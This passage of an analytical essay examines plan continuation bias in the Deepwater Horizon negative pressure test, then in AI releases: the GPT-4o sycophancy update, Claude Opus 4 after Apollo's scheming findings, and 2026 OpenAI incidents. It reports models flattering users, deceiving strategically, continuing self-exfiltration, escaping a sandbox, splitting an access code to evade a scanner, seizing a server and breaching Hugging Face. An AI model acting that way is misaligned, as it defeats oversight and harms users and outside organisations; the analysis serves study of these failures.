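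The rig was finishing a well called Macondo, in about 5,000 feet of water off Louisiana. BP ran the project, Transocean supplied the rig and its drilling crew, and Halliburton did the cementing. The fullest account of the evening is the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), written by Fred Bartlit's legal team for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) covers the same hours and focuses more on why the crew's decisions made sense to them.

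Jason Anderson, the Transocean supervisor who reportedly explained the pressure away, died that night, and so did the driller, Dewey Revette. Bob Kaluza and Don Vidrine, BP's day-shift and night-shift managers on the rig, survived but declined to speak to Bartlit's team. The team worked from notes that BP's own investigators had taken, from testimony and from the recorded pressures. Transocean disputes what the BP witnesses say about Anderson.

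### What the test checks

While a crew drills a well, they keep it filled with a heavy fluid called mud, whose weight holds back the oil and gas in the rock. At Macondo the crew had lined the well with steel pipe and pumped cement to the bottom to seal it. Before the rig could leave, they had to replace the mud with seawater in the top 3,300 feet of the well and in the riser, the pipe that joins the well to the rig. Seawater is much lighter than mud, so the cement would then have to hold back the oil and gas. The only backup was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, which would help only if someone noticed a leak and closed the valves in time.

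A negative pressure test creates these conditions while the crew can still reverse them. The crew pumps seawater down the drill pipe, which pushes the mud up past the blowout preventer. They then close a rubber ring in the preventer around the drill pipe, so the fluid in the riser no longer presses on the well. They open the drill pipe at the rig, let out the trapped pressure until the gauge reads zero, close the pipe and wait. If the pressure climbs, fluid is entering the well. The well passes if, for a sustained period, the pressure stays at zero with the pipe closed and nothing flows out with the pipe open.

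The well had passed another pressure test earlier that day, but that one pushed outwards on the steel pipe. Only the negative test could check the cement at the bottom.

The crew could have predicted how much pressure would be trapped at the start. The Chemical Safety Board calculated it by treating the drill pipe and the space around it as two arms of a U-shaped tube. The pressure of a column of fluid in pounds per square inch (psi) is its height in feet, times its weight in pounds per gallon, times 0.052. Below the preventer, both arms should have held seawater, so their pressures cancel out.

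| Fluid above the preventer | Height (feet) | Weight (pounds per gallon) | Pressure (psi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud, outside the drill pipe | 3,746 | 14.2 | 2,766 |
| Spacer, outside the drill pipe | 1,255 | 16 | 1,044 |
| Seawater, inside the drill pipe | 5,001 | 8.55 | 2,223 |

The trapped pressure should therefore have been 2,766 + 1,044 − 2,223 = 1,587, or about 1,600 psi. The gauge showed about 2,300.

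The most likely reason is that some of the spacer, a dense fluid that keeps the mud and seawater apart, was still below the preventer. The written plan assumed the pumps delivered 96.1% of their theoretical volume, but the true figure was close to 90%. Over 805 barrels, that difference left the crew about 50 barrels short. BP later calculated that the spacer had cleared the preventer by 12 feet, but the calculation assumed that none of it had sunk back through the lighter seawater.

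Nobody in the drilling cabin seems to have calculated the expected pressure that day. The Chemical Safety Board points out that the crew had no target figure and no particular reason to suspect a problem. The 2,300 psi reading was a warning only to someone who knew it should have been 1,600, much as a margin of 8 rods meant little to a reactor operator who didn't know about the graphite.

### Pressure that kept coming back

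Two pipes, the drill pipe and a narrower one called the kill line, ran from the rig to the space below the closed preventer, so their gauges should have shown the same pressure when both were open to the well. When the crew first connected them, at about 4:55 pm, both gauges showed 1,250 psi. Pressure then jumped in the drill pipe and dropped in the kill line. Over the next three hours the crew tried four times to get the well pressure to stay at zero.

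| Time (pm) | What the crew opened | Barrels that came out | Drill pipe pressure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:58 | Drill pipe, which would not go below 260 psi | 23 to 25, by most accounts | Rose to 1,262 psi |
| 5:26 | Drill pipe, down to zero | 15 | Rose to 773 psi, and still rising |
| 5:53 | Kill line, which took the drill pipe almost to zero | 3 to 15 | Rose to 1,400 psi |
| After 6:40 | Kill line, down to zero | Less than 1 | Still 1,400 psi |

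After the first attempt, the crew noticed the fluid in the riser dropping and shone a torch down the opening in the rig floor. They concluded that the rubber ring had not closed tightly and that fluid from the riser was leaking past it into the well, which would also raise the pressure.

This was a reasonable explanation, since such leaks are not uncommon and the well had passed its other test. If the ring was leaking, tightening it should stop the fluid level in the riser from dropping. The crew tightened it and topped up the riser with 20 to 25 barrels of mud, and the level held.

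Tightening the ring should also have kept the pressure down, but it didn't. At 5:26 the crew got the drill pipe to zero and closed it, and the pressure climbed to 773 psi before they released it again. About 15 barrels came out, whereas a sealed well would have released three to five. By then the leak past the ring could no longer explain the rise. The National Commission's investigators count this as a failed test in its own right and say the only explanation left was that the cement had not sealed the well.

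Nobody on the rig treated the test as a failure. According to one witness, Kaluza said, "Let's open the kill line and see what happens." The line spurted water until the crew shut it. Pressure in the drill pipe then began to climb again, and after a little over half an hour it had reached 1,400 psi. This time Kaluza, Vidrine and the drilling crew all recognized that the pressure needed explaining.

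### The bladder effect

Anderson, who had just come on shift, reportedly said that the heavy fluid in the riser was pressing down on the rubber ring, which was passing the pressure on to the well beneath it, like a hand pressing on a full bladder. He told the two BP managers that this happened all the time, and Revette said that he had seen it too. A BP trainee asked about this explanation and accepted the answer.

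Every industry expert the National Commission's investigators consulted said that no such effect exists. Even if it did, opening the pipes would have released the pressure, and the crew had opened them three times. The theory also fits badly with what happened next, because if the ring had been squeezing the fluid below it, the pressure would have shown up in the kill line as well.

Vidrine wanted a new test on the kill line. He said BP's permit specified the kill line, but the investigators think the drill pipe reading worried him too. The crew filled the line, opened it and watched it for 30 minutes from about 7:15. Nothing flowed, so the well had passed by the kill line alone, but the pressure on the drill pipe was still 1,400 psi. Vidrine later told BP that he kept talking about that pressure for so long that the crew found it humorous. At about 7:55 they accepted the test.

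Nobody knows why the kill line read zero. The leading explanation is that the spacer blocked it. BP had made the spacer from leftover material normally used to plug cracks in the rock, and had pumped in 454 barrels when 200 is typical. Once the material had been through the well, BP could legally dump it in the sea instead of paying to treat it as hazardous waste. The company that supplied it had warned that it might congeal in narrow spaces, and the kill line was just over three inches wide. Other possible causes are a valve closed by mistake, leftover mud or frozen gas.

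### What the readings meant together

The crew found a separate explanation for each problem they recognised. They attributed the first rise in pressure to the leaking ring and the 1,400 psi to the bladder effect. They seem to have had no explanation for the 2,300 psi at the start, the rise to 773 psi after they tightened the ring, or the extra barrels.

Two faults would have explained all the test results. Oil and gas were getting past the cement, so the pressure returned whenever the crew released it and too much fluid came out. Spacer had slipped below the preventer, which explains the high reading at the start, and had then blocked the kill line. The crew already knew that fluid from the riser had leaked past the ring. Later analysis found that 1,400 psi was roughly the pressure the reservoir would have produced at the surface with no cement in the well.

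When the two gauges disagreed, the crew should also have suspected the one showing zero. A blocked line shows zero whether or not the well is leaking, but a sealed well cannot push the pressure back up to 1,400 psi.

The odds method from the mountain pass example shows how much depended on the bladder effect. Vidrine recalled about 50 earlier negative tests, none of which had failed, so suppose he started with odds of 1 to 50 that the cement was bad. The other numbers are invented. If a leaking well would show zero on the kill line one time in ten, because of a blockage, the zero divides the odds by 10. If a sealed well would show a lasting 1,400 psi only one time in a thousand, that reading multiplies the odds by 1,000. Together they give odds of 100 to 50, or a two in three chance that the cement has failed. But if 1,400 psi "happens all the time" in sealed wells, as one man claimed, that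 reading doesn't change the odds, and the zero lowers them to 1 to 500.

Even a 1 in 500 chance of a leak was too high to go on. BP was renting the rig for about $533,000 a day, so another five hours, enough to flush out the spacer and repeat the whole test, would have cost about $110,000 in rent. If a blowout costs a billion dollars, which is a low figure even without counting lives, retesting is worth that rent when the chance of a blowout is above about 1 in 9,000. If the crew could also expect to catch a leak later nine times out of ten, the chance of a blowout was 1 in 5,000, nearly twice that threshold. Even someone who completely believed in the bladder effect should have cleared the lines and tested again.

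A written standard would have made these judgments easier. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test, and the Chemical Safety Board found that the rig had used at least six different procedures since 2007. US regulators did not require the test, though they tightened the rules afterwards. The most detailed instructions that day came from a drilling fluids specialist who was working out how much to pump. The instructions said only that the crew should conduct the test, without giving expected pressures or volumes, defining a pass or explaining what to do if the test failed. Kaluza admitted, "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails."

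Kaluza and Vidrine both described a successful test as one with no flow. By that standard the kill line passed, and the pressure in the drill pipe could seem secondary. If there had been a written pressure limit for each pipe, nobody would have needed to win an argument with Anderson.

The evidence was also spread over several people. Kaluza missed much of the preparation because he was in his office, and may have missed the start of the first test. Vidrine arrived during the shift change at six. According to the Chemical Safety Board, there were gaps between what the two men understood, and Vidrine said later that he would probably have acted differently had he known what Kaluza knew. The driver in the mountain pass example had to remember her own earlier cues, whereas on the rig the early readings came during one shift and the decision during the next.

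### Signs of flow after the test

At 8:02 the crew began pumping seawater to push the mud out of the riser. By about 8:50 the fluid in the well was too light to hold back the oil and gas, which began to flow in. Around then, Vidrine spoke by telephone to Mark Hafle, a BP engineer in Houston. He said there had been issues with the test but that the crew had resolved them. Hafle had the rig's data on his screen, but the investigators found no sign that the two discussed the test further.

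The pressure in the drill pipe should have fallen steadily as seawater replaced mud, but it rose by about 100 psi between 9:01 and 9:08. The crew then stopped the pumps to check whether the returning fluid was clean enough to release into the sea. Fluid kept flowing from the well for about a minute longer than normal, and over the next six minutes the pressure rose another 250 psi with the pumps off.

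The investigators call these clear signs, but the Chemical Safety Board objects that they know how the evening ended and have models of the well built afterwards. The objection is fair for the early signs. A rise of 100 psi appeared as a slight bend in a line on a screen. The crew were also emptying tanks, moving mud between pits and using cranes, all of which disturbed the flow readings. The technician BP had hired to provide a second check on the data took a ten-minute break at about nine, and when he went back over the record he saw nothing wrong.

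At about 9:27 p.m. the crew noticed that the kill line and drill pipe pressures disagreed again, and at 9:30 they stopped the pumps. With the pumps off, the drill pipe pressure rose about 550 psi in five minutes. They let some pressure out, and it rose again by 600 psi. Some of them had seen the same thing happen after 5 p.m. They looked for a fault in the valves and pipes at the surface, but they do not seem to have checked whether the well was flowing, the most basic test for a leak. A colleague who came into the cabin found Anderson and Revette concerned but calm.

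Between 9:40 and 9:43 mud came up over the rig floor. Anderson closed the preventer at 9:41, but gas was already in the riser above it. The first explosion came at 9:49.

Expectation bias fits this last hour better than it fits the test itself. Once the crew believed that the cement was sound, they did not expect a leak from below and interpreted each odd pressure as an equipment problem. The Chemical Safety Board similarly describes the crew as neither idle nor complacent, but working hard on the wrong problem.

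The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014) found that Transocean's drill crew failed to shut the well in time between 9:31 and 9:38, and that other work going on at the time hindered their monitoring of it. It also found that poor maintenance had disabled the blowout preventer's automatic function, which would otherwise have sealed the well after the explosions. The oil might then not have run into the Gulf for 87 days. That would not have made the decision at 7:55 any better, just as the decision to land at Little Rock would have been no better if the spoilers had deployed.

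The court cleared the companies that made the preventer and supplied the drilling fluids. Experts and witnesses told the National Commission's team that the final decision on the test belongs to BP's manager on the rig, though any of the crew could have stopped the work. The team thinks the group's wish to agree probably blurred this responsibility. BP's managers deferred to Anderson because he had more experience of the rig. Anderson's employer later argued that its drillers were tradesmen who could not have been expected to interpret the results.

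### Late and over budget

By 20 April the well was at least 38 days behind schedule. BP had planned to spend $96 million on it but had spent more than $142 million. BP had asked its partners for more money three times, and the well was in the slowest and most expensive tenth of comparable wells.

The National Commission's investigators list nine decisions at Macondo that increased the risk when a safer alternative was available. Seven of them saved time, and the effect of the other two was unclear. BP chose a less conventional spacer, used fewer devices to centre the steel pipe in the hole, and did not survey the finished cement with instruments. It had sent home the team that could have done the survey, because no cement seemed to have leaked into the rock. The last listed decision on the rig before the final pumping was not to investigate the pressure test further.

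The investigators chose the list to illustrate decisions that added risk and might have saved time, so seven out of nine is less damning than it sounds. The list leaves out decisions that took extra time. For example, BP had kept the well open for several days to take measurements, and on the last evening the crew spent about five hours preparing and running the test. Without a count of those decisions, the list can't show how strongly BP favoured speed.

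Evidence about the incentives is more direct. BP recorded how long every task took and compared it with the fastest time on record. It judged its senior drilling staff partly on speed and cost, and their annual bonuses could exceed $100,000. Its list of risks for Macondo covered their effect on time and cost but not safety. However, BP told staff in its code of conduct to stop work if they had safety concerns, and almost everyone working on the well said they had felt no unusual pressure. As with the pilots in the Presage survey, such denials are weak evidence.

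The clearest written example of a trade-off between time and safety is an email about the centring devices. A Halliburton engineer had recommended more of them, but John Guide, the BP manager in Houston responsible for the rig's work, objected that they might get stuck and that "it will take ten hrs to install them." He told investigators that waiting would have carried its own risks. He may be right, but the investigators found that nobody had compared the risks systematically.

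They concluded that the overruns probably had a "conscious or unconscious" effect on decisions. They describe people who made each choice with efficiency in mind and never considered the combined effect on the well's safety. That is a serious criticism, but it does not establish that anyone recognized the danger and chose to save money anyway.

The overrun was no reason to hurry on 20 April. BP could not recover the $142 million, and five more hours would have lengthened a 38-day delay by only about half a per cent. A crew running late might have dreaded a failed test, because it would have meant repairing the cement, perhaps for days. But the cement needed repairing whether or not anyone found out, so this was not a good reason to avoid checking again.

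### A gamble, a bias or a lack of knowledge

Schedule pressure can lead to disaster in different ways. A manager may gamble by going on despite knowing that *p* × *L* is larger than *C*, or may be biased, underestimating *p* because they want to finish. A manager may also never estimate *p* at all, and BP's staff ashore seem to have come closest to this. They had no figure for the chance that the cement would fail, and nobody had tested the spacer material for that use or assessed what would happen if it ended up in the wrong place.

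There is little sign that anyone on the rig knowingly gambled. Anderson and Revette were working directly above the well, and they stayed there trying to close it until the explosion killed them. The Chemical Safety Board reasonably assumes that the crew would not have continued if they had thought a blowout was a real possibility. A week after the disaster, Kaluza still described the test results as "rock solid", and he wrote to BP's management to suggest the bladder effect as part of the explanation. He had an interest in defending himself, but a man who had knowingly taken a chance would have been unlikely to choose that defence.

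The Chemical Safety Board attributes the error to confirmation bias. The crew had recovered from several earlier problems with the well, Halliburton had reported that the cementing went well, and the well had passed its first pressure test. Each success made it easier to believe the next one. Anderson's last appraisal had praised his decisions, which gave his theory more weight than it deserved.

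The second test counts partly against this diagnosis. People who only want to confirm a belief don't usually run another test that could prove them wrong, and Vidrine insisted on one. The crew's mistake came afterwards, when they let a good result on the kill line override a bad one on the drill pipe without finding out why the two differed. If the drill pipe had passed first and the kill line had then shown 1,400 psi, they probably wouldn't have dismissed the second result so readily, though nobody can check this.

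Poor training explains much of what happened. Kaluza was standing in for the rig's usual BP manager and had not done that job on the Deepwater Horizon before, and Transocean did not train its crews to run or interpret the test. This explains well why nobody recognised signs such as the 2,300 psi and the extra barrels. It explains the 1,400 psi less well, because drilling crews do learn to watch for signs of oil and gas entering a well, including a pressure that returns every time they release it. The lack of training also matters less than it seems, because people didn't need to understand the reading to see that it needed explaining, and everyone in the cabin had seen that.

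Fatigue may also have contributed. Revette was on the 20th day of a 21-day stint, and the two BP managers were due to rotate shifts at two the next morning. The Chemical Safety Board had no record of how anyone had slept, however, and drew no conclusion. It also could not say whether a tour by visiting executives, who spent about five minutes in the cabin, had distracted the crew.

Plan continuation bias explains why the doubts were all settled in the same direction, which these other explanations do not. The drilling was over. A BP supervisor with more than 30 years in the industry testified that once the last pipe is in and cemented, the men on the rig think, "we have finished this well", and turn their minds to the next job. In that frame of mind, a crew treats a strange reading as something to clear up before leaving. The crew's decision fits the definition used here because the leak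 had made the plan unsafe and the decision was unsound given what they knew. The two gauges could not both be right, and the crew could easily have repeated the test.

It is harder to say how strongly the plan influenced the decision. Kaluza still defended the bladder effect a week after the blowout, when there was no plan left to continue, which suggests that he believed in it. An unhurried crew with the same false belief would have made the same decision. But they would have had less reason to accept the belief without checking it, and they could have checked it by phoning BP's engineers ashore. The engineers could have told them that there was no such thing as a bladder effect, and Guide said later that he would have expected the rig to call about those readings.

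## Two AI releases of 2025: the GPT-4o update and Claude Opus 4

The Deepwater Horizon crew had conflicting readings from two gauges and believed the one that let them finish. In April 2025 the AI company OpenAI faced a milder version of this problem when it was about to update GPT-4o, the model behind its ChatGPT chatbot. The measurements looked good, but some of its testers thought something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update and withdrew it within days. Four weeks later its rival Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, after an outside evaluator had advised against releasing an early version. In both cases people had some evidence of misalignment before the release, meaning that an AI system was behaving in ways its developers did not intend.

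### From a trained model to a release

A lab first trains a model on a huge amount of text, which gives it general abilities, and then shapes how it behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the second step. Staff train the model on examples of ideal answers. Then the model writes its own answers, signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might reward correct answers and another answers that users like, so the weight on each strongly affects the finished model.

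At the time, OpenAI ran four kinds of check on a model it might release. Offline evaluations tested the model on fixed sets of questions in areas such as maths and coding. Experienced staff talked to it at length to get a feel for it, which the company calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations looked mainly at what a malicious user could do with it, and a bad result could block the release. Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model, and the company compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one.

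Anthropic's process for a major new model was longer. According to its *System Card* (2025), the safety report published with Claude Opus 4, staff tested copies of the model saved at various points in training, as well as the final candidate. One team reported on dangerous capabilities and a second team criticised the report. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" then decided which safeguards the model needed. Shortly before launch, employees tried out the model in roughly its final form.

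The last checks on a model happen when little work remains, which is a good reason to finish. But the complete model exists only at this point, so some faults can't show up earlier.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. Late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

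The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a scoring signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI notes that users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main scoring signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The driver on the mountain pass made a similar mistake by judging each cue separately, but OpenAI did test the combined model before releasing it.

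Those tests gave little warning. The offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. No release check measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and some were researching related problems such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work had not become part of the release process. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy, but some worried about the change in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

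Measurements favoured releasing the GPT-4o update, but testers' impressions counted against it. OpenAI launched it because the users in the trial had responded well. A week later, it described the decision as "the wrong call" and wrote that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

OpenAI's reasoning was unsound because the A/B test could not detect the problem, although measurements usually deserve more weight than a feeling. The test measured whether people liked the model, and people often like being agreed with, so a sycophantic model could be expected to do well. The test also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the fault. The kill line at Macondo was weak evidence for a similar reason, since it was probably blocked.

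Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one update in 20 has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers are four times as likely to call a faulty update "off" as a sound one. If they call an update "off", the probability that it is faulty rises from 5% to about 17%. A good A/B result then lowers the probability to 4% if sound updates are five times as likely as faulty ones to get that result, but leaves it at 17% if both are equally likely to get it. A company that considers a bad release ten times as bad as a postponed one should postpone when the probability reaches 10%, so it should release the update in the first case and postpone it in the second.

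The real threshold is hard to estimate. Postponing would have done little harm, because ChatGPT already had a working model and OpenAI thought the update too subtle to announce. That suggests a threshold below 10%. But OpenAI could withdraw a bad update quickly, which limits the harm and so raises the threshold, though it couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

In hindsight, the testers' comment may also seem like stronger evidence than it was. OpenAI doesn't say how often the testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they thought most updates felt slightly off, the company could learn very little from this comment.

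Calling this plan continuation bias requires some sign that the plan to launch affected how OpenAI read the evidence. OpenAI's description of its choice is one such sign. The company asked whether it should withhold the update because of subjective doubts alone, so launching was the default and the testers had to give a reason to stop. Flight crews in a "go" frame of mind reason in much the same way.

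But a company that always trusts its numbers over its testers would have made the same decision without any attachment to the plan. If OpenAI has also launched an update that testers loved but that did badly in A/B tests, it was probably favouring the plan. OpenAI hasn't described such a case, and it doesn't mention a deadline in either of its posts. Its staff also began reversing the launch within a day of concluding that the model was misbehaving, which people attached to a plan tend not to do. The launch therefore looks more like a misunderstanding of what a test could measure than plan continuation bias.

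OpenAI promised to treat hallucination (made-up facts), deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only an impression and the A/B results were good. Until then, its tests for hallucination and deception had mostly tracked progress and had not been used to block releases. The company was also adding a test for sycophancy to the release checks, and it planned to let volunteers try some models early. But it did not specify how strong an impression had to be, and one like "slightly off" would be hard to act on even under the new policy.

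### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's evidence was more specific. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo reported more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

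Anthropic writes that its own staff had seen similar behavior. The snapshot was far too willing to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before anyone uses it. Anthropic thinks this explains most, but not all, of what Apollo found. It also thinks Apollo's tests were too artificial to show the absolute level of risk, but it calls the increase over its previous model "highly concerning".

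While investigating, staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only training examples that included harmful system prompts. They put the examples back, but they don't think the omission was the sole cause, and they also needed to make several other changes to the training. Early snapshots had almost always gone along with requests to run deceptive apps, but the final model did so about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

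Anthropic also had an automated system hold 414 conversations with the final model, many of them meant to provoke bad behaviour. Staff spent many hours reading transcripts from the final model and from earlier snapshots. Just before launch, the company asked employees to spend at least an hour looking for anything surprising in Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. They filed more than 100 formal reports, none of which raised a major new concern about misalignment. Anthropic considered this only "weak assurance" that it hadn't missed anything.

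However, Anthropic released the final model without results from Apollo's tests on it. It wrote that it believed, based on similar tests of its own, that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use, but it gave no reason for not repeating Apollo's tests. Eleos AI Research, another outside group, interviewed the model about its possible welfare and did check its findings on the final version, so an outside recheck was possible in at least one case. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called not bringing Apollo back a "strange choice", but judged companies that admit no such risks to be far worse.

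A recheck would have been useful partly because a severe fault can hide milder ones. Apollo had examined a model that obeyed harmful system prompts far too readily, and nobody outside Anthropic could tell how much deceptive behaviour would remain once the company fixed that.

On 19 June, four weeks after the release, Apollo Research partly answered this question with *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, which compares the early snapshot with the released model. The rate of scheming, Apollo's term for this kind of deceptive behaviour, had roughly halved in the milder tests but had not changed significantly in the tests that pushed the model hardest. Even the lower rate was above that of every model in Anthropic's Sonnet line. The extra training had therefore helped, but Anthropic had been somewhat too hopeful in thinking that the model now behaved like others in use, at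 least judging by the comparison with the Sonnet models on these tests.

Apollo Research also explained that it had meant its advice as a "soft recommendation" not to deploy that snapshot before further investigation and safety training, and that it was still unsure whether it had been too cautious. It hadn't known how Anthropic had trained the model or which safeguards would surround it, and found it hard to predict behaviour in ordinary use from its tests. On this reading, Anthropic did most of what Apollo wanted. But the advice in the system card doesn't include that condition, and Apollo gave this explanation only after the release.

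Anthropic discovered another problem too late to fix it. If tests led the model to believe that it had already begun copying itself off Anthropic's servers without permission, it would generally carry on. The company added training against this only near the end of development, and it acknowledges that the behaviour was still largely present in the released model. It released the model anyway because it believed that models rarely start such attempts and that its security would stop them. If both claims were right, the extra danger of releasing the model would be very small, but they came from the company that wanted to release it and had little time left to test them.

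Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 showed concerning behaviour in many respects but did not pose a major new risk. It judged the model about as prone to misbehave as its predecessors, but warned that a more capable model could still be somewhat more dangerous. It released the model on 22 May with stricter safeguards than any earlier Claude model had, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones. That concern was unrelated to Apollo's advice. Anthropic's assessment of misalignment was a first attempt, and the company did not state how much deceptive behaviour would have stopped the release.

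Claude Opus 4 does not look like a clear case of plan continuation. Anthropic changed the model in response to the evidence, much as a flight crew that arrives too high corrects its descent in time. The weakness in its response is that it did not repeat the evaluation that had produced the warning.

### Why the two companies acted differently

| | GPT-4o update | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| When the doubts arose | During the last checks | While training was still under way |
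| How specific they were | Behaviour "felt" slightly off | High rates of deception in tests, with written advice |
| Who had them | Some of OpenAI's own testers | An outside evaluator and Anthropic's own staff |
| What the company released | The version that testers had doubts about | A later version, after more training |
| What waiting would have cost | A later start for a minor update | A delay to the company's strongest model, or perhaps some days for a recheck |

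OpenAI had less to lose by waiting than Anthropic did, yet it released its model unchanged, so the potential losses from a delay do not explain the difference. Anthropic was launching its most capable model into a close race. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's two new models had beaten OpenAI's latest on a test of software engineering, with Google's behind them, so Anthropic might have lost customers during a long delay. Neither company has published an estimate of what it would have lost by waiting.

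The quality of the evidence explains more. Orasanu and Martin thought ambiguous cues lead people to continue with a plan, and OpenAI's cue was very ambiguous. Its testers sensed that something was wrong but couldn't say what, so nobody knew what to fix or measure. Apollo, by contrast, had named the behaviour and measured how often it occurred.

It also matters who raises the doubt. Apollo put its advice in writing, and Anthropic would have found it awkward to ignore a warning that Apollo could later discuss in public. An employee's remark that a model feels off usually leaves no such record. But Anthropic says its own staff had already seen most of the same problems, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo.

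Timing is probably just as important. During training, a developer can act on a warning by changing the next stage of work, without abandoning the plan. OpenAI, by contrast, would have had to hold back a finished update. Anthropic's response to Apollo is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to an equally strong warning just before a launch. The closest test is the problem Anthropic found very late. It accepted that risk and went ahead, though the evidence was also less alarming.

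### What the public record leaves out

Most of what we know about both decisions comes from the companies that made them. The software developer Simon Willison criticised OpenAI's first explanation as "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025). The second explanation is unusually frank, since OpenAI reports overriding a warning. But it leaves out how many testers had doubts, how strongly they expressed them, who made the decision and whether anyone argued for waiting. OpenAI also had a reason to present the launch as an honest misreading of data, which is less embarrassing than haste.

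Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing advice against its own model. But it chose what to include, and it has not disclosed whether it had fixed a release date before Apollo reported, whether employees kept using the snapshot that Apollo had advised against using even internally, or when Apollo did its assessment. An example that Apollo published contains dates from late April, about three weeks before the release, but Apollo invents dates for its test scenarios, so this is only a hint. If the assessment did take place in late April, there was probably time to repeat the tests.

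Public cases are also not a random sample. Fortune noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for late or missing safety reports on their latest models. A company that goes ahead despite a warning and publishes nothing will not appear in a comparison like this one unless the release fails as visibly as the GPT-4o update did. We therefore can't tell how often labs press on, just as accident reports can't show how often pilots do.

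Outside testing can fill some of these gaps. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's models for sycophancy and other problems in the early summer of 2025. Because the models were already public, the results could correct a developer's claims about a model but could not influence the decision to release it. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists several later assessments of OpenAI models at or near their final form. A repeat test of Claude Opus 4 would have been most useful at that stage.

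## Paused training and a withdrawn release at AI labs in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both released finished models in 2025 despite late doubts. In 2026 both companies halted planned work, and OpenAI called off a release a few weeks before it was due. Most of these stops followed incidents in which models in training or under test got past their limits and, in several cases, into other organisations' computers. The companies' own accounts include enough dates to examine how early they had the evidence they eventually acted on.

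### Warnings at OpenAI from May to July

OpenAI's first pause involved a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited use by staff, the model did things that the company's tests had not covered. In one case it had instructions to post its results only on Slack, an office messaging service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. In another case it split an access code in two so that a scanner would not recognise it.

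OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that can halt a session. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and judged that the monitor's remaining misses were minor. Limited access resumed several weeks before OpenAI described the episode on 20 July. OpenAI has not given the dates of the pause, so we can't tell how quickly it acted, but stopping caused little disruption because only staff were using the model.

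Meanwhile, agents (models that act on their own using software tools) were doing similar things in OpenAI's research systems, which the company monitored much less. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident gives the dates.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents were passing messages through a shared software server and reaching the internet without permission | No stop on record |
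| 27 June | A security alarm came from agents in a hacking test, who were using the server as a message board and a way into the network | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the server | Took it offline, rebuilt it and restarted hacking tests on 7 July |
| 20 July | Agents had probably broken into another company | Ended the hacking test |
| 25 July | The same, in more detail | Stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

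The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July, and it announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had linked the attack to its own models. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" them. The model's training ended 60 days after the first sighting.

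The advice on 27 June is more defensible than it sounds. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so activity that would be alarming elsewhere is weak evidence of trouble there. Different people also held different pieces of the evidence, as at Macondo. One team had seen the agents' messages in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp that the message board existed or why it mattered.

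The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. Agents that should only have fetched software from the server had controlled it for more than a week. OpenAI closed the holes it knew about but did not change the agents' tendency to look for new ones, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon made a similar mistake when they tightened the rubber ring, which fixed a real fault but left the more serious one in place.

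Stopping the test on 27 June would have taken little time. Assuming it took one day, and counting only OpenAI's lost time, stopping was worthwhile if it had more than a 1 in 14 chance, about 7%, of preventing the later 14-day pause in training. The threshold is much lower if the harm to Hugging Face is included. However, a stop in June might have prevented nothing, given how quickly agents got out again after the repairs in July. A stop in May would have had a better chance, because the agents that set up a second message board on 8 July had trained while the first one was in use.

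Outsiders have not examined these early decisions closely. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study AI risks, to analyse the incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents.

### Two weeks without training, then GPT-6 Astra

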